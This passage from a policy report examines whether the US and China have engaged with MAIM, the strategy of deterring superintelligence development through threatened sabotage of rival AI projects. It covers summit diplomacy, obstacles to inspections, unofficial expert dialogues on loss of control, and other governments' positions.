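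Superintelligence reached the leaders' agenda that autumn. Trump had begun to say "super intelligence" in place of AI, and China's foreign ministry responded that it "attaches importance" to this, as CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported. In Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed the subject with great interest but had not gone into what it meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Since they had not defined superintelligence, they are unlikely to have agreed which steps towards it would justify an attack. The United States had also tightened its limits on AI chips just before the meeting, an issue that had blocked progress in Geneva.

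#### Why inspections are far off

*MAD problem* takes its title from the nuclear standoff, but it doesn't mention MAIM or sabotage. It discusses inspections as the most ambitious of several possible forms of cooperation. Inspectors might visit sites, or data centres might report their activity to an international body like the one that monitors nuclear material. According to the article, both are a long way off.

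China's wariness is a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, who hope the threat of sabotage will push states into accepting inspections. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment says Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically stronger partner, and officials remember the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed in the 19th century. Some in China suspect that requests for safety data are a trick to obtain technical secrets. Hendrycks's proposed AI inspectors are meant to ease this worry, but China would first have to trust them. China could also see a demand for access backed by threats as another unequal treaty.

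Another obstacle is that both governments want to keep the means of sabotage. Werbach's analysis for Perry World House, *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (2025), identifies several areas where the two might work together, including safety research and common ways of testing models. He does not mention MAIM, but he lists the ability to disrupt an enemy's AI systems among the dangerous capabilities that neither country is likely to give up. Werbach sees this as a limit on what they can agree on, whereas MAIM relies on both countries keeping that ability to deter each other.

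#### Unofficial talks

Any discussion of MAIM between Chinese and American experts has probably been unofficial. Ruwitch (2026), in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, described a network of unofficial dialogues at universities and think tanks, and *MAD problem* says that some have taken place in secret.

Shortly before the May summit, Mark Beall travelled to China for an exchange with Chinese counterparts, together with Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology and Karson Elmgren of IAPS. Beall has forecast sabotage in other work, but in Kelly, Beall and Elmgren's *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), the three say they went to make the American case on loss of control. This was a sensible choice, since loss of control threatens both countries and neither has to accuse the other of planning an attack to discuss it. Chinese officials also already make this part of the argument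 in public. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that collects such statements in support of international coordination, quotes Xi Jinping calling for measures "to forestall loss of control".

### Other governments and international bodies

It is unclear whether other governments have taken up MAIM. The research for this report did not cover official documents from the United Kingdom, the European Union or the United Nations, or the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment of AI risks, so it does not show whether they name MAIM or share its reasoning.

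Searching the safety report for "malfunction" is an unreliable way to find mentions of MAIM. Xiao explains that the report sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, so the word will appear often and nearly always mean an AI system failing on its own. Searching for "MAIM" and its authors' names would give fewer false matches.

These governments also have less at stake in the basic version of MAIM. The United States and China hold about 90% of the world's most advanced computing power, according to *MAD problem*, and the standoff is mainly between states that could build superintelligence or stop another state from building it. One writer wanted Britain and France to announce their own red lines because they have nuclear weapons and capable intelligence services, but the United States and China can be in a MAIM standoff whether or not Britain or France endorses the idea.
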